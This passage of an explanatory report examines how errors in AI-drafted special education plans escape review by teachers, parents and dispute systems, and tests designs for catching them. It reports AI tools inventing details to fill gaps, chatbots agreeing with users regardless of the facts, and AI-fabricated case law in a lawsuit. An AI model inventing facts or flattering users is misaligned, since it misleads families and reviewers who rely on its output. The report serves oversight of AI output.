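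Parents who read little English can have an interpreter at the meeting, but IDEA has no equally explicit rule about translating the plan. They may hear the plan only once, with little chance to compare it with anything. Blad reports that developers at a 2024 Stanford event proposed AI tools to translate plans and simplify their language for families. These tools could help a parent find a false statement, but even a perfect translation of the seventh-grader's draft would leave out the speech-to-text.

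### Written notice and disclosure

Parents should get another chance to object when the school sends prior written notice, which it must do a reasonable time before it changes a child's services or refuses a change the parents want. The notice can lead parents to the records behind a proposal, but it is less useful for finding what a plan omits. For example, if nobody proposed or rejected speech-to-text, the school has no reason to mention it in the notice.

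Schools don't always send the notice on time. In the Washington case, notice of a decision to evaluate the student reached the parent more than two weeks after the meeting about it, and the parent received no notice of the amendment that corrected the name.

The notice also doesn't have to mention AI. No state seems to require schools to tell parents that AI drafted a plan, although CDT and some researchers recommend it. Blad reported in October 2025 that only Ohio and Tennessee required districts to adopt any AI policy, and that other states' guidance was mostly about students' use of AI. For now, parents usually have to ask whether AI was used. The Advocacy Circle, which offers families AI-supported guidance, suggests also asking whether the district has approved the tool and how staff check drafts for accuracy and bias.

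If a school told parents only that it "used AI," they would be more watchful but wouldn't know where errors were likely. Telling them which sections AI drafted and which records it received would help more. If the seventh-grader's parents learned that nobody had uploaded his evaluation, they would have a good reason to check the draft against it.

Disclosure could also make parents distrust a plan that the teacher had checked thoroughly. It would be worse if a school relied on disclosure instead of reviewing the plan itself, then blamed the parents for not objecting. Parents are members of the team, but they are not responsible for proofreading the school's work.

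### How often disputes leave the school

IDEA gives parents three main ways to pursue a dispute. They can file a written complaint, which the state investigates. They can try mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides reach an agreement. Or they can file a due process complaint, which may lead to a hearing with witnesses and evidence.

The latest national figures come from the Center for Appropriate Dispute Resolution in Special Education (CADRE), a federally funded center. Bateman (2026), in *Special Education Disputes Are Increasing*, summarizes its October 2026 report on the 2024-25 school year:

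| Route | Number in 2024-25 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written state complaint | 10,610 filed | 59% of investigation reports found a violation |
| Mediation | 13,197 requested, 7,336 held | 47% of mediations ended in agreement |
| Due process complaint, outside New York | About 14,200 filed | 8.57% reached a full decision; about 74% ended without a hearing |

The third row excludes New York because the state moved many cases into a separate system, which made national filings seem to fall by 38.6%. Filings outside New York rose by 6.7%. The 14,200 figure is an estimate based on the changes Bateman reports, and it implies roughly 1,200 full decisions.

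About 8 million students qualify for special education, so there was about one state complaint for every 750 of them. Even if every complaint had been about an error in a plan, investigators would have seen very few plans.

Written complaints have since risen sharply, from 7,907 in 2024-25 to 11,523 in 2025-26 across 31 surveyed states, according to the Council for Exceptional Children's *States Report an Increase in Special Education-Related Complaints*. Due process requests rose by only about 2%. *Special education state complaints jump nearly 50%* (Arundel, 2026) reports that the survey's organizers think cuts to the U.S. Department of Education's civil rights office may be one reason. That office reached resolution agreements in just 1% of its pending cases in 2025, according to Higher Ed Dive's *OCR resolved only 1% of cases in 2025, report shows*.

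Complaints can increase without plans getting worse. *Why have special education complaints in Maryland increased 200% since 2022?* (Richman, 2026) lists a single advocate in Montgomery County among the possible causes. If one person can noticeably raise a state's total, many families elsewhere may have grounds to complain but nobody to help them. Hearings are even harder to pursue alone. *Legal Update for Special Education Law* (Conrad, 2026) reports that only 112 of Pennsylvania's 900 hearing requests in 2024-25 came from people without a lawyer.

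### What investigators and hearing officers can fix

Investigators often check whether a school followed the plan, which doesn't help if the plan is wrong. In the Washington case, the parent complained that the student had not received the note-taking app. OSSE replied that the school did not have to provide the app because it was not in the final plan. If the seventh-grader's parents complained that he had no speech-to-text, they could get the same answer and would then have to challenge the plan itself.

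Some states seem reluctant to hear that kind of challenge. The Arizona Department of Education (2026) lists 141 allegations that it did not investigate in fiscal year 2026 and classed 11% of them as "IEP Team Decisions". Illinois may be more open to such complaints. Conyer, Eulass and Postelmans report in *Themes and Trends in Conflict Resolution* that the development of the plan came first among the issues in state complaints there in 2024-25.

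Parents also have only one year to file a state complaint, and usually two to request a hearing. OSSE did not examine whether the school had wrongly removed a reading program from the student's plan, because the team had made that decision too long ago.

At a hearing, a procedural error counts as a denial of an appropriate education only if it impeded the child's right to that education, significantly impeded the parents' chance to take part in decisions, or deprived the child of educational benefit. Even when an error did none of these things, hearing officers can order the school to follow the rules. Parent Advocacy Portal's *Aspire Charter School Prevails on Nearly All Claims in Autism FAPE Dispute* describes a case in which a California charter school had no new plan ready at the start of the school year and the judge ordered one hour of staff training.

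In another California case, a district completed an assistive technology assessment four months late. The judge held that the delay did not deny the student an appropriate education, because his parents had moved him to a private school before the team reviewed the assessment, according to Parent Advocacy Portal's *District Wins Across the Board*.

The seventh-grader's parents would probably not win anything at a hearing over the false sentence about noise. They would have a much better case over the 60 minutes if they could show he needed more instruction to make appropriate progress. State investigators can act on smaller faults. OSSE ordered the school system to send the missing notice without first deciding whether its absence had harmed the student.

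States also monitor districts without waiting for a complaint. An inspector who samples plans can easily find an empty section or a late review, but would have to read the seventh-grader's evaluation to find fault with his 60 minutes. State systems can also have problems. A 2024 federal review found that Louisiana had no procedures to ensure that its mediators knew special education law, according to WBRZ's *Louisiana education department says it is addressing special education concerns* (2026).

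### Parents with their own AI tools

Parents can now ask a chatbot to explain a plan or look for gaps in it. Some experts think this is contributing to the rise in complaints, but Arundel (2026) calls the evidence "more anecdotal than empirical" in *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?*

CADRE's *A Parent's Guide to Using AI for Advocacy in Special Education* (2026) recommends chatbots for learning terms, organizing concerns and preparing questions for a meeting. It describes AI translation as generally accurate but advises parents to confirm the meaning with a bilingual person they trust. It also warns that AI makes mistakes about special education law and tends to agree with the user. If a parent asks whether the school is giving her son too little help, the chatbot may therefore answer yes regardless of what the plan contains.

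CADRE also tells parents not to enter the child's plan or evaluations into AI tools, because most are not confidential. This advice is sensible, but it prevents the most useful check, since a chatbot would need both the evaluation and the draft to discover that the speech-to-text is missing. If the parents describe the plan only in general terms, the chatbot can suggest asking about assistive technology, but they would have to look up the recommendation themselves. That question might still be enough to expose the omission.

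The risks grow when parents use AI for formal complaints. CADRE warns that AI-drafted filings often contain errors or omit information, which can get them delayed or dismissed. It also advises parents not to let a chatbot decide when to escalate a dispute, because a phone call might resolve it without damaging their relationship with the school.

Professionals can make the same mistakes. In *Wilkes v. Canyons School*, a Utah case that Perry Zirkel describes for NASET, the parents wanted to pursue claims older than the two-year limit, and their argument relied on cases that AI had invented. In May 2026 the federal court sided with the district on the time limit and ordered the parents' lawyer to pay the district $7,000. Zirkel presents the case as the first appearance of AI in special education litigation. No published decision seems to address a plan that a school drafted with AI.

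### Whether the later checks are independent

Suppose a teacher and a parent each catch half of the errors in a draft. If the parent were just as likely to catch an error the teacher missed as one the teacher caught, a quarter of the errors would get past both. But suppose half of the errors are easy to spot and half are hard, and each reader catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each still catches half overall, yet 41% of the errors get past both. Adding a third reader with the same catch rates would reduce that only to 36.5%.

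Far fewer errors would remain if the parent and teacher were good at catching different ones. If the parent caught 90% of the errors that were hard for the teacher and 10% of the others, only 9% of all errors would remain.

Parents probably add something close to this second kind of check on false claims about a child's behavior, especially if the teacher has only just met the child. For service minutes and missing accommodations, the first example is more realistic. The teacher, the parents and the rest of the team can read the same draft and find nothing odd, because the evidence against it is in the evaluation. A parent's chatbot has the same limitation if it is given only the draft, and it may treat an 80% target as normal, as the school's tool did.

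The annual review adds a year of progress data. The team might notice that the seventh-grader's reading had improved too little and ask whether 60 minutes was enough. But they could easily attribute the slow progress to his dyslexia, and they could not tell from the data that he should have had speech-to-text.

IDEA generally requires a new evaluation at least every three years, unless the parents and the school agree it is unnecessary. Parents who disagree with the school's evaluation can ask for an independent one at public expense. A new evaluator would test the student without relying on the draft and might recommend speech-to-text again, but he could be in tenth grade by then.

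## Designs that make review work

Other people read a special education plan after the teacher finishes it, but most of them see only the draft, and some don't look until a year later, so the best time to find an error is before she signs. A school can change the order of her work, how the AI tool presents its text, which questions she has to answer, and who checks the plan after her. Researchers have tested most of these changes on other tasks, but apparently none on a complete plan.

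### Deciding before reading the draft

If a number in a draft can bias a reviewer's judgment, reviewers can protect themselves by writing down their own number first. Before opening the tool, the teacher in the hypothetical seventh-grader's case would read his evaluation and record the minutes of reading instruction it supports, the accommodations it recommends and the needs that deserve a goal. She would then compare the draft with her notes.

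In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether 150 people in Spain judged cases more accurately before or after seeing an AI's rating. They read witness statements about three crimes and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also saw ratings from a made-up AI system, one of which contradicted the statements. In that case, 66.2% of those who made their judgment before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who made it afterwards.

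The advantage was no longer clear at the next step. The people who had judged first saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it, and only 43.2% gave the right answer. In the other group, 34.2% had been right at the same step, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, judging first again improved initial judgments but not the answers people gave after seeing the wrong rating.

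Experts seem to hold on to their first answers more firmly. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eight recorded provisional answers before seeing the AI's, while the other 11 saw the AI's answers from the start. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group agreed with it 65% of the time and the second group 71%. The first group changed only 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so deciding first took no extra time.

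The forms people filled in may explain part of this contrast. The radiologists' own answers stayed in place unless they changed them, whereas Agudo's participants had to start from the AI's rating. A school's form could therefore keep the teacher's 90 minutes as the entry and show the tool's 60 beside it, so that the tool's number takes effect only if she changes the entry.

Deciding first can also make people ignore good advice. The AI in the X-ray study was more accurate than the radiologists. On findings that experts usually agree about, radiologists who decided first were right slightly more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less often when the AI was right (94% against 96%). The study was too small to confirm differences of that size.

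*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reports a trial with 70 clinicians in which it made little difference whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the clinician. Diagnostic accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, against 75% with traditional resources. A teacher usually knows far more about the child than the tool does, so she has less to lose by deciding before she sees its suggestions, although a novice might miss a useful idea for a goal.

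A teacher who has no time to take notes can at least read the evaluation before the draft. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated products such as a camera and a dog leash after reading customer reviews and an AI summary. The summaries had more influence on people who read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either order. Participants also tended to underestimate how much the summaries had swayed them. Shopping is very different from choosing services for a child, but changing the reading order takes no extra time.

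This design fails if the teacher writes her first answers from memory. She might put down 60 minutes because that is what most of her students get, and the draft would then seem to confirm it. Her notes also have to remain proposals, because treating them as settled when she meets the parents would replace the risk of anchoring with a risk of predetermination.

### Outlines and blanks

Readers tend to polish finished prose. Mian and Obinna suggest that developers tune plan generators to produce bulleted outlines, so that a trained person would have to consider each suggestion and write it up. If the tool returned only the words "sensitivity to noise", the seventh-grader's teacher would have to write a sentence about it, and would probably notice that she had nothing to say. But she would lose some of the time the tool had saved her, because the tool is best at turning notes into sentences.

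A tool can also leave a field blank when it has no information. The tools that Mian and Obinna tested tended to fill it in anyway. When asked for a behavior plan for an unnamed 16-year-old, one of them named the student "Jordan". The Mesquite district's tool is closer to the better design because it highlights fields the teacher hasn't filled in.

Blank fields matter because people rarely say they don't know once they have an answer in front of them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When participants with AI advice were offered money for accuracy, the rate rose only to 7%. A teacher who sees an empty reading-speed field can tell that she needs to test the student, but if the field contains a believable number, she may never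 ask whether anyone measured it.

A tool could also prompt the user for missing information before it writes anything. Lauritsen and Westermann (2025), in *In With the Old*, gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the requirements for three kinds of document and five flawed texts of each kind. The model generated questions about what was missing, the researchers answered them, and the model wrote the final version.

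| Document | Questions covered every gap | Final text met the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to a landlord | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sales contract | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Employment contract | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

None of the 15 final texts contained an invented fact. The model did worst at writing the employment contract, which had to follow a template's fixed wording, even though it had asked all the right questions. With so few texts, the percentages mean little, but the results suggest that a tool can be good at finding gaps in a form and still need a person to check how it fills them.

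A tool can flag only the gaps it has instructions to look for. It can detect an empty field for service minutes, but speech-to-text belongs in a list of accommodations, which looks complete with three items in it even if speech-to-text is missing. Teachers can also fill blanks out of habit. If the tool left all of the seventh-grader's targets empty, his teacher might type 80% into every one.

### Links and lists

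When a tool links each statement in a draft to its source record, a reviewer can check the statement without searching for the evidence. The claim that the seventh-grader is sensitive to noise would have no link or would link to an unrelated passage. In Lijo's model of checking time, making errors easier to find reduces both missed errors and total work.

Unlike an explanation of the tool's reasoning, a link takes the reader to something the tool didn't write. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm.

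The teacher still has to open the links, because a page full of them can look well supported even if several lead to passages that don't back up the claims. A link can also lead to a mistake in last year's plan.

Links also can't reveal omissions, because a missing statement has no link. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start with a list of facts in the source record and check whether each one appears in the draft. A tool that flags likely omissions may not be enough, since the one Bedi and colleagues tested made no clear difference to how many omissions the clinicians found.

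The length of the list matters. Fox and colleagues tested ways for AI models to check clinical notes. One simple checker listed about 62 facts from each consultation and looked for every one in the note. It flagged 98.7% of the notes that had nothing important missing, because no sensible note includes everything a patient says. A list for a special education plan could be limited to the evaluation's recommendations, the amounts of service it supports, the student's current scores and the parents' concerns. For the seventh-grader, that might come to 20 items. His teacher would write beside each item where it appears in the plan or why the team left it out.

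The list can be incomplete. Fox and colleagues wrote some of their consultations from their own fact sheets. AI models recovered 646 of the 650 facts in these consultations, though this counts only the extractions that passed a quality check. Facts may be harder to extract from a psychologist's evaluation than from a conversation. If the same tool also wrote the draft, it could miss the same recommendation both times, and the list would then make the omission harder to see. A teacher with one evaluation to read would do better to make the list herself.

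### Questions that force a considered answer

Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for techniques that interrupt a quick, intuitive response and make a person think the problem through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested some of these techniques on people who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. As Agudo and colleagues describe the results, people who had to answer before they saw wrong AI advice did better, and followed the advice less, than people who saw it at the start, though no group completely avoided the advice's influence.

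Other forcing techniques make the user wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. Fogliato and colleagues report that such techniques improved performance and reduced reliance on AI, but slowed decisions. Later and related tests had mixed results. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which guided reflection, combined with explanations, reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. Fogliato and colleagues cite one study that found only marginal gains from recording a prediction first, and an earlier study of their own that found no effect.

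For a special education plan, the wording of the question put to the teacher probably matters most. She can answer "Have you reviewed this goal?" without looking at anything, but she would have to open the student's data to honestly answer "What were his last three scores, and how did you get from them to this target?" That second question would expose the repeated 80% in the seventh-grader's goals, because she would have to give the same unconvincing answer several times.

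The questions stop working if the tool asks too many of them. By the 20th plan of the year, a teacher may have a stock answer for each, or she may paste the question into the chatbot and let it write the justification. Schools should therefore save these questions for a few decisions, such as service minutes and goal targets. They should also expect complaints from teachers, since the radiologists who had to answer first found the AI less useful than the others did. A district that judged its software by teacher satisfaction might remove the questions even if they were protecting students.

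### A second person

Someone whose job is to check the text can remove many errors. In the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, the transcriptionists made most of the corrections before the physician read the document. Two special education teachers could do something similar by exchanging drafts, provided each also gets the student's evaluation. A colleague who sees only the draft can improve the writing but would probably miss the errors the teacher missed. Exchanging drafts also takes time from two teachers who are already short of it, and each may check less carefully because the other is checking too.

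Agudo and colleagues go further and recommend that people make the decision, AI provide a second opinion, and a third party settle any disagreement. In a school, the IEP team could be the third party. If the teacher recorded 90 minutes and the tool proposed 60, the team would see both numbers and the page of the evaluation that supports one of them.

Requiring a second review only when someone changes a draft gives reviewers a reason to leave drafts unchanged. In Catalonia, prison officials use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. When an official changes the estimate, a different person has to validate the change, according to Agudo and colleagues. Officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. Many things could explain that figure, but the rule makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. A district would create the same incentive if it required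 a principal's approval whenever a teacher increased the service minutes in a draft plan. Reviewing a random sample of all drafts, including the unchanged ones, would avoid this.

### A second model

An AI checker is much cheaper than a colleague and can read every plan, but it needs to assess each one independently. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI sometimes saw the clinician's opinion before giving its own, with instructions to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first. A checker that sees the teacher's conclusions may likewise repeat them, and its agreement would then be very weak evidence that they are right.

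Fox and colleagues ran the most detailed test of AI checkers in an August 2026 study of clinical notes. They paired notes that matched the consultation with copies that each contained one error. They removed a fact in 293 pairs and added or altered one in 202. AI models then judged the notes against the consultation transcript.

Fox and colleagues first measured how often a checker scored the flawed copy of a note below the correct one, counting ties as half, so that guessing would score 0.5. They tested eight versions of the usual approach, which asks a model whether a note is accurate or complete. These scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. The researchers' explanation is that a model can point to a false statement in the note but not to something missing from it.

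In practice, a checker has only one note, with no correct version to compare it with. The study therefore also measured how many notes with an omission each checker flagged, and how many correct notes it flagged by mistake. Asking the same model eight times, rewording the instructions and having software search for better instructions all failed to produce a checker that could detect omissions well enough to be usable.

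The checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version did this in several steps and flagged a note only if a critical fact was missing. It detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions, falsely flagged 2.7% of the correct notes, and cost $0.45 per note. A second version did everything in one request for about five cents. It detected 36.9% of the notes with omissions and falsely flagged 6.2% of the correct ones. The first version identifies the missing fact, but the second gives only a score, so the reader has to search for the omission.

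Suppose these checkers worked equally well on special education plans, and 30 of every 100 drafts had an omission. The expensive version would flag about nine drafts, seven of them correctly. About 25% of the 91 drafts it passed would still have an omission, compared with 30% before the check. With the cheaper version, 22% of the passed drafts would. A flag from either checker would be well worth following up, but a teacher would still need to review unflagged drafts carefully.

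The results changed on real output from commercial AI scribes. The expensive version flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier audit had found nothing wrong. For the cheaper version, the figures were 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these false alarms may have been errors that the audit missed. After the researchers reset the cheaper version's threshold using the real notes, it detected 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms. A school district would similarly have to reset the threshold using its own plans.

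Both versions almost always missed an omission when the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The expensive one caught none of 57 such omissions and the cheaper one caught four. This could be a serious weakness in special education. If the seventh-grader's present levels included the fact that he does well with speech-to-text, a checker could overlook its absence from the accommodations list. Only that list would commit the school to providing the software.

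In a study by Fox and colleagues, a physician settled ten cases in which the expensive version and the best ordinary checker disagreed, and sided with the expensive version every time. The physician did not know which was which, but was a co-author of the study, and the team has a commercial interest in the results. Most of the improvement came from making the model judge each fact separately, not from the list of facts alone, which suggests that a school using such a list might have its reviewers do the same. The study did not test whether a list helps human readers.

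### How to measure review

A school can measure how often its teachers catch errors by giving them drafts with planted ones. The planted errors should resemble real ones and include omissions that teachers can find only by checking the student's evaluation. Some drafts should have no errors, to show whether teachers change things that were already right. The drafts should be for invented students, because an error planted in a real student's plan could end up in the version the parents sign.

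Small tests give only rough estimates. If teachers found ten of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. That result would still refute a claim that they catch nearly all errors.

Planted errors show what teachers can do when they may suspect a test. To find out what gets through in ordinary work, someone has to audit signed plans against the source record. The auditor should not know which plans involved AI, and the sample should include plans written without it. Lijo recommends this kind of blind comparison because it measures both the time that AI saves and the extra defects that remain in the finished work. He combines the two in a break-even cost:

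break-even cost of a defect = minutes saved per plan / increase in the share of plans with a defect

If AI saved 45 minutes per plan but five more plans in every 100 had a defect, it would save time overall only if each defect took less than 15 hours to put right (45 minutes / 0.05 = 900 minutes). The seventh-grader would lose 18 hours of reading instruction over a school year, so errors like the one in his plan would lose more time than the tool saved.

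A district may have defective plans even if an audit finds none. If a share *p* of all plans is defective, the chance that *n* randomly chosen plans are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest *p* reasonably compatible with a clean audit, about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a district audits 30 randomly chosen plans and finds no defects, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of its plans are defective. It would need to find no defects in 300 plans to bring the limit down to 1%, and one defective plan among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

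The rule assumes that the district chose the plans at random and that the auditor finds every defect. If she overlooks one defective plan in five, 300 clean audits support a limit of about 1.25%. The result also applies only to the tool and the kinds of students in the sample, so the district may have to repeat the audits after a major software update.

Most schools lack the resources for 300 audits, but they can discover a serious problem with far fewer. If 30% of plans had a defect, ten audits would find at least one defective plan 97% of the time.

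Counting edits is much easier, but it doesn't show whether the edits are right. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong rating. Another 67 wrongly changed it to "medium" when the witness statements clearly supported the opposite rating. Counting changes would have suggested that 83% of participants corrected the AI, although only 39% reached the right answer. The count would be misleading in the same way if a team raised the seventh-grader's 60 minutes to 75.

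A tick-box is weaker still. It can show that a teacher accepted responsibility for the plan, which may be useful in a dispute, but it doesn't show whether she spent an hour reading the evaluation or never opened it.

### Time, training, records and authority

None of these designs will work if the teacher has to rush. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists adjusted their assessments toward an AI system's output whether or not this improved them, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure. Using AI well can also take longer than working without it. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but needed more time. If a district fills all the time saved on drafting with other duties, teachers will have none of it left for review.

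Training should include the tool's error rate, which Agudo and colleagues think reviewers need to know. A teacher who has practiced on drafts with planted errors, and then seen which ones she missed, knows better where to look than one who has only heard that AI makes mistakes. This practice would have to continue as the tools change, but in the winter 2025 survey that Peetz Stephens cites, only 9% of teachers reported ongoing training on AI.

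The teacher also needs the same records the tool used, preferably open beside the draft. If the tool draws on attendance data or test scores she can't see, she has no way to check its summary. She should also be able to see which records the tool did not receive, since one missing evaluation can explain many errors.

Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to discard a draft and write the plan herself, without having to justify the extra time. Correcting a bad draft line by line can take longer than starting over, and it leaves the draft's priorities in place. If her principal expects every plan in 45 minutes because the district paid for the software, she doesn't have this authority in practice.

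### The seventh-grader's draft again

Suppose the seventh-grader's district combined these designs. His teacher first lists the recommendations and figures in his evaluation, including speech-to-text software and 90 minutes of specialized reading instruction. She enters the 90 minutes in the district's form as her proposal. She also records his latest scores and what they suggest about a reasonable target for each goal.

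She opens the AI tool only after this, and it drafts the present levels as an outline with links to the records. It still proposes 60 minutes, but the form shows this number beside her 90, and she can see from the evaluation that hers is right. The point about noise has no link. She doesn't remember any such difficulty, so she removes the point and makes a note to ask his parents. The tool leaves the goal targets blank and prompts her for the data she used to set each one. She sets different targets for reading speed, spelling and written work.

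Next, she looks for each item on her list in the part of the plan where it belongs. Speech-to-text is missing from the accommodations, so she adds it. A second AI model, which has his records but not her notes, makes its own list and compares it with the draft. If she had overlooked the missing software, the model probably would not have caught it.

Before the meeting, the student's parents receive the draft and the reviewer's list of what the evaluator recommended, so they don't have to reread the whole evaluation. The team can still choose a different number of service minutes, but someone has to write down the reason. The district keeps the first draft and everything the AI tool received, and it may audit the plan a few months later.

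| Fault in the draft | Step most likely to catch it | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes instead of 90 | Recording the evaluation's figure first | She copies the wrong figure, or the team compromises on 75 |
| Missing speech-to-text | Checking each recommendation against the plan | She leaves it off her list, or accepts a mention in the present levels |
| False sensitivity to noise | Looking for the source of each statement | Last year's plan contains the same mistake and provides a link |
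| 80% target in every goal | Blank targets with a question about his data | She types 80% each time and gives a stock reason |

Nobody has timed or tested this combination. If making the list and checking the draft took 20 minutes each, the teacher would spend 40 minutes on them, nearly as long as the 45 minutes Mesquite's teachers report for preparing an entire plan. A school could save time by using the full procedure only for new plans and major changes, but mistakes in old plans would then be more likely to go uncorrected.

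Every step also depends on the records being right. If the evaluator had never tested the boy's spelling and his teacher had not noticed that he struggles with it, her list would not mention spelling, the second model would find nothing missing, and an auditor would pass a plan without a spelling goal.
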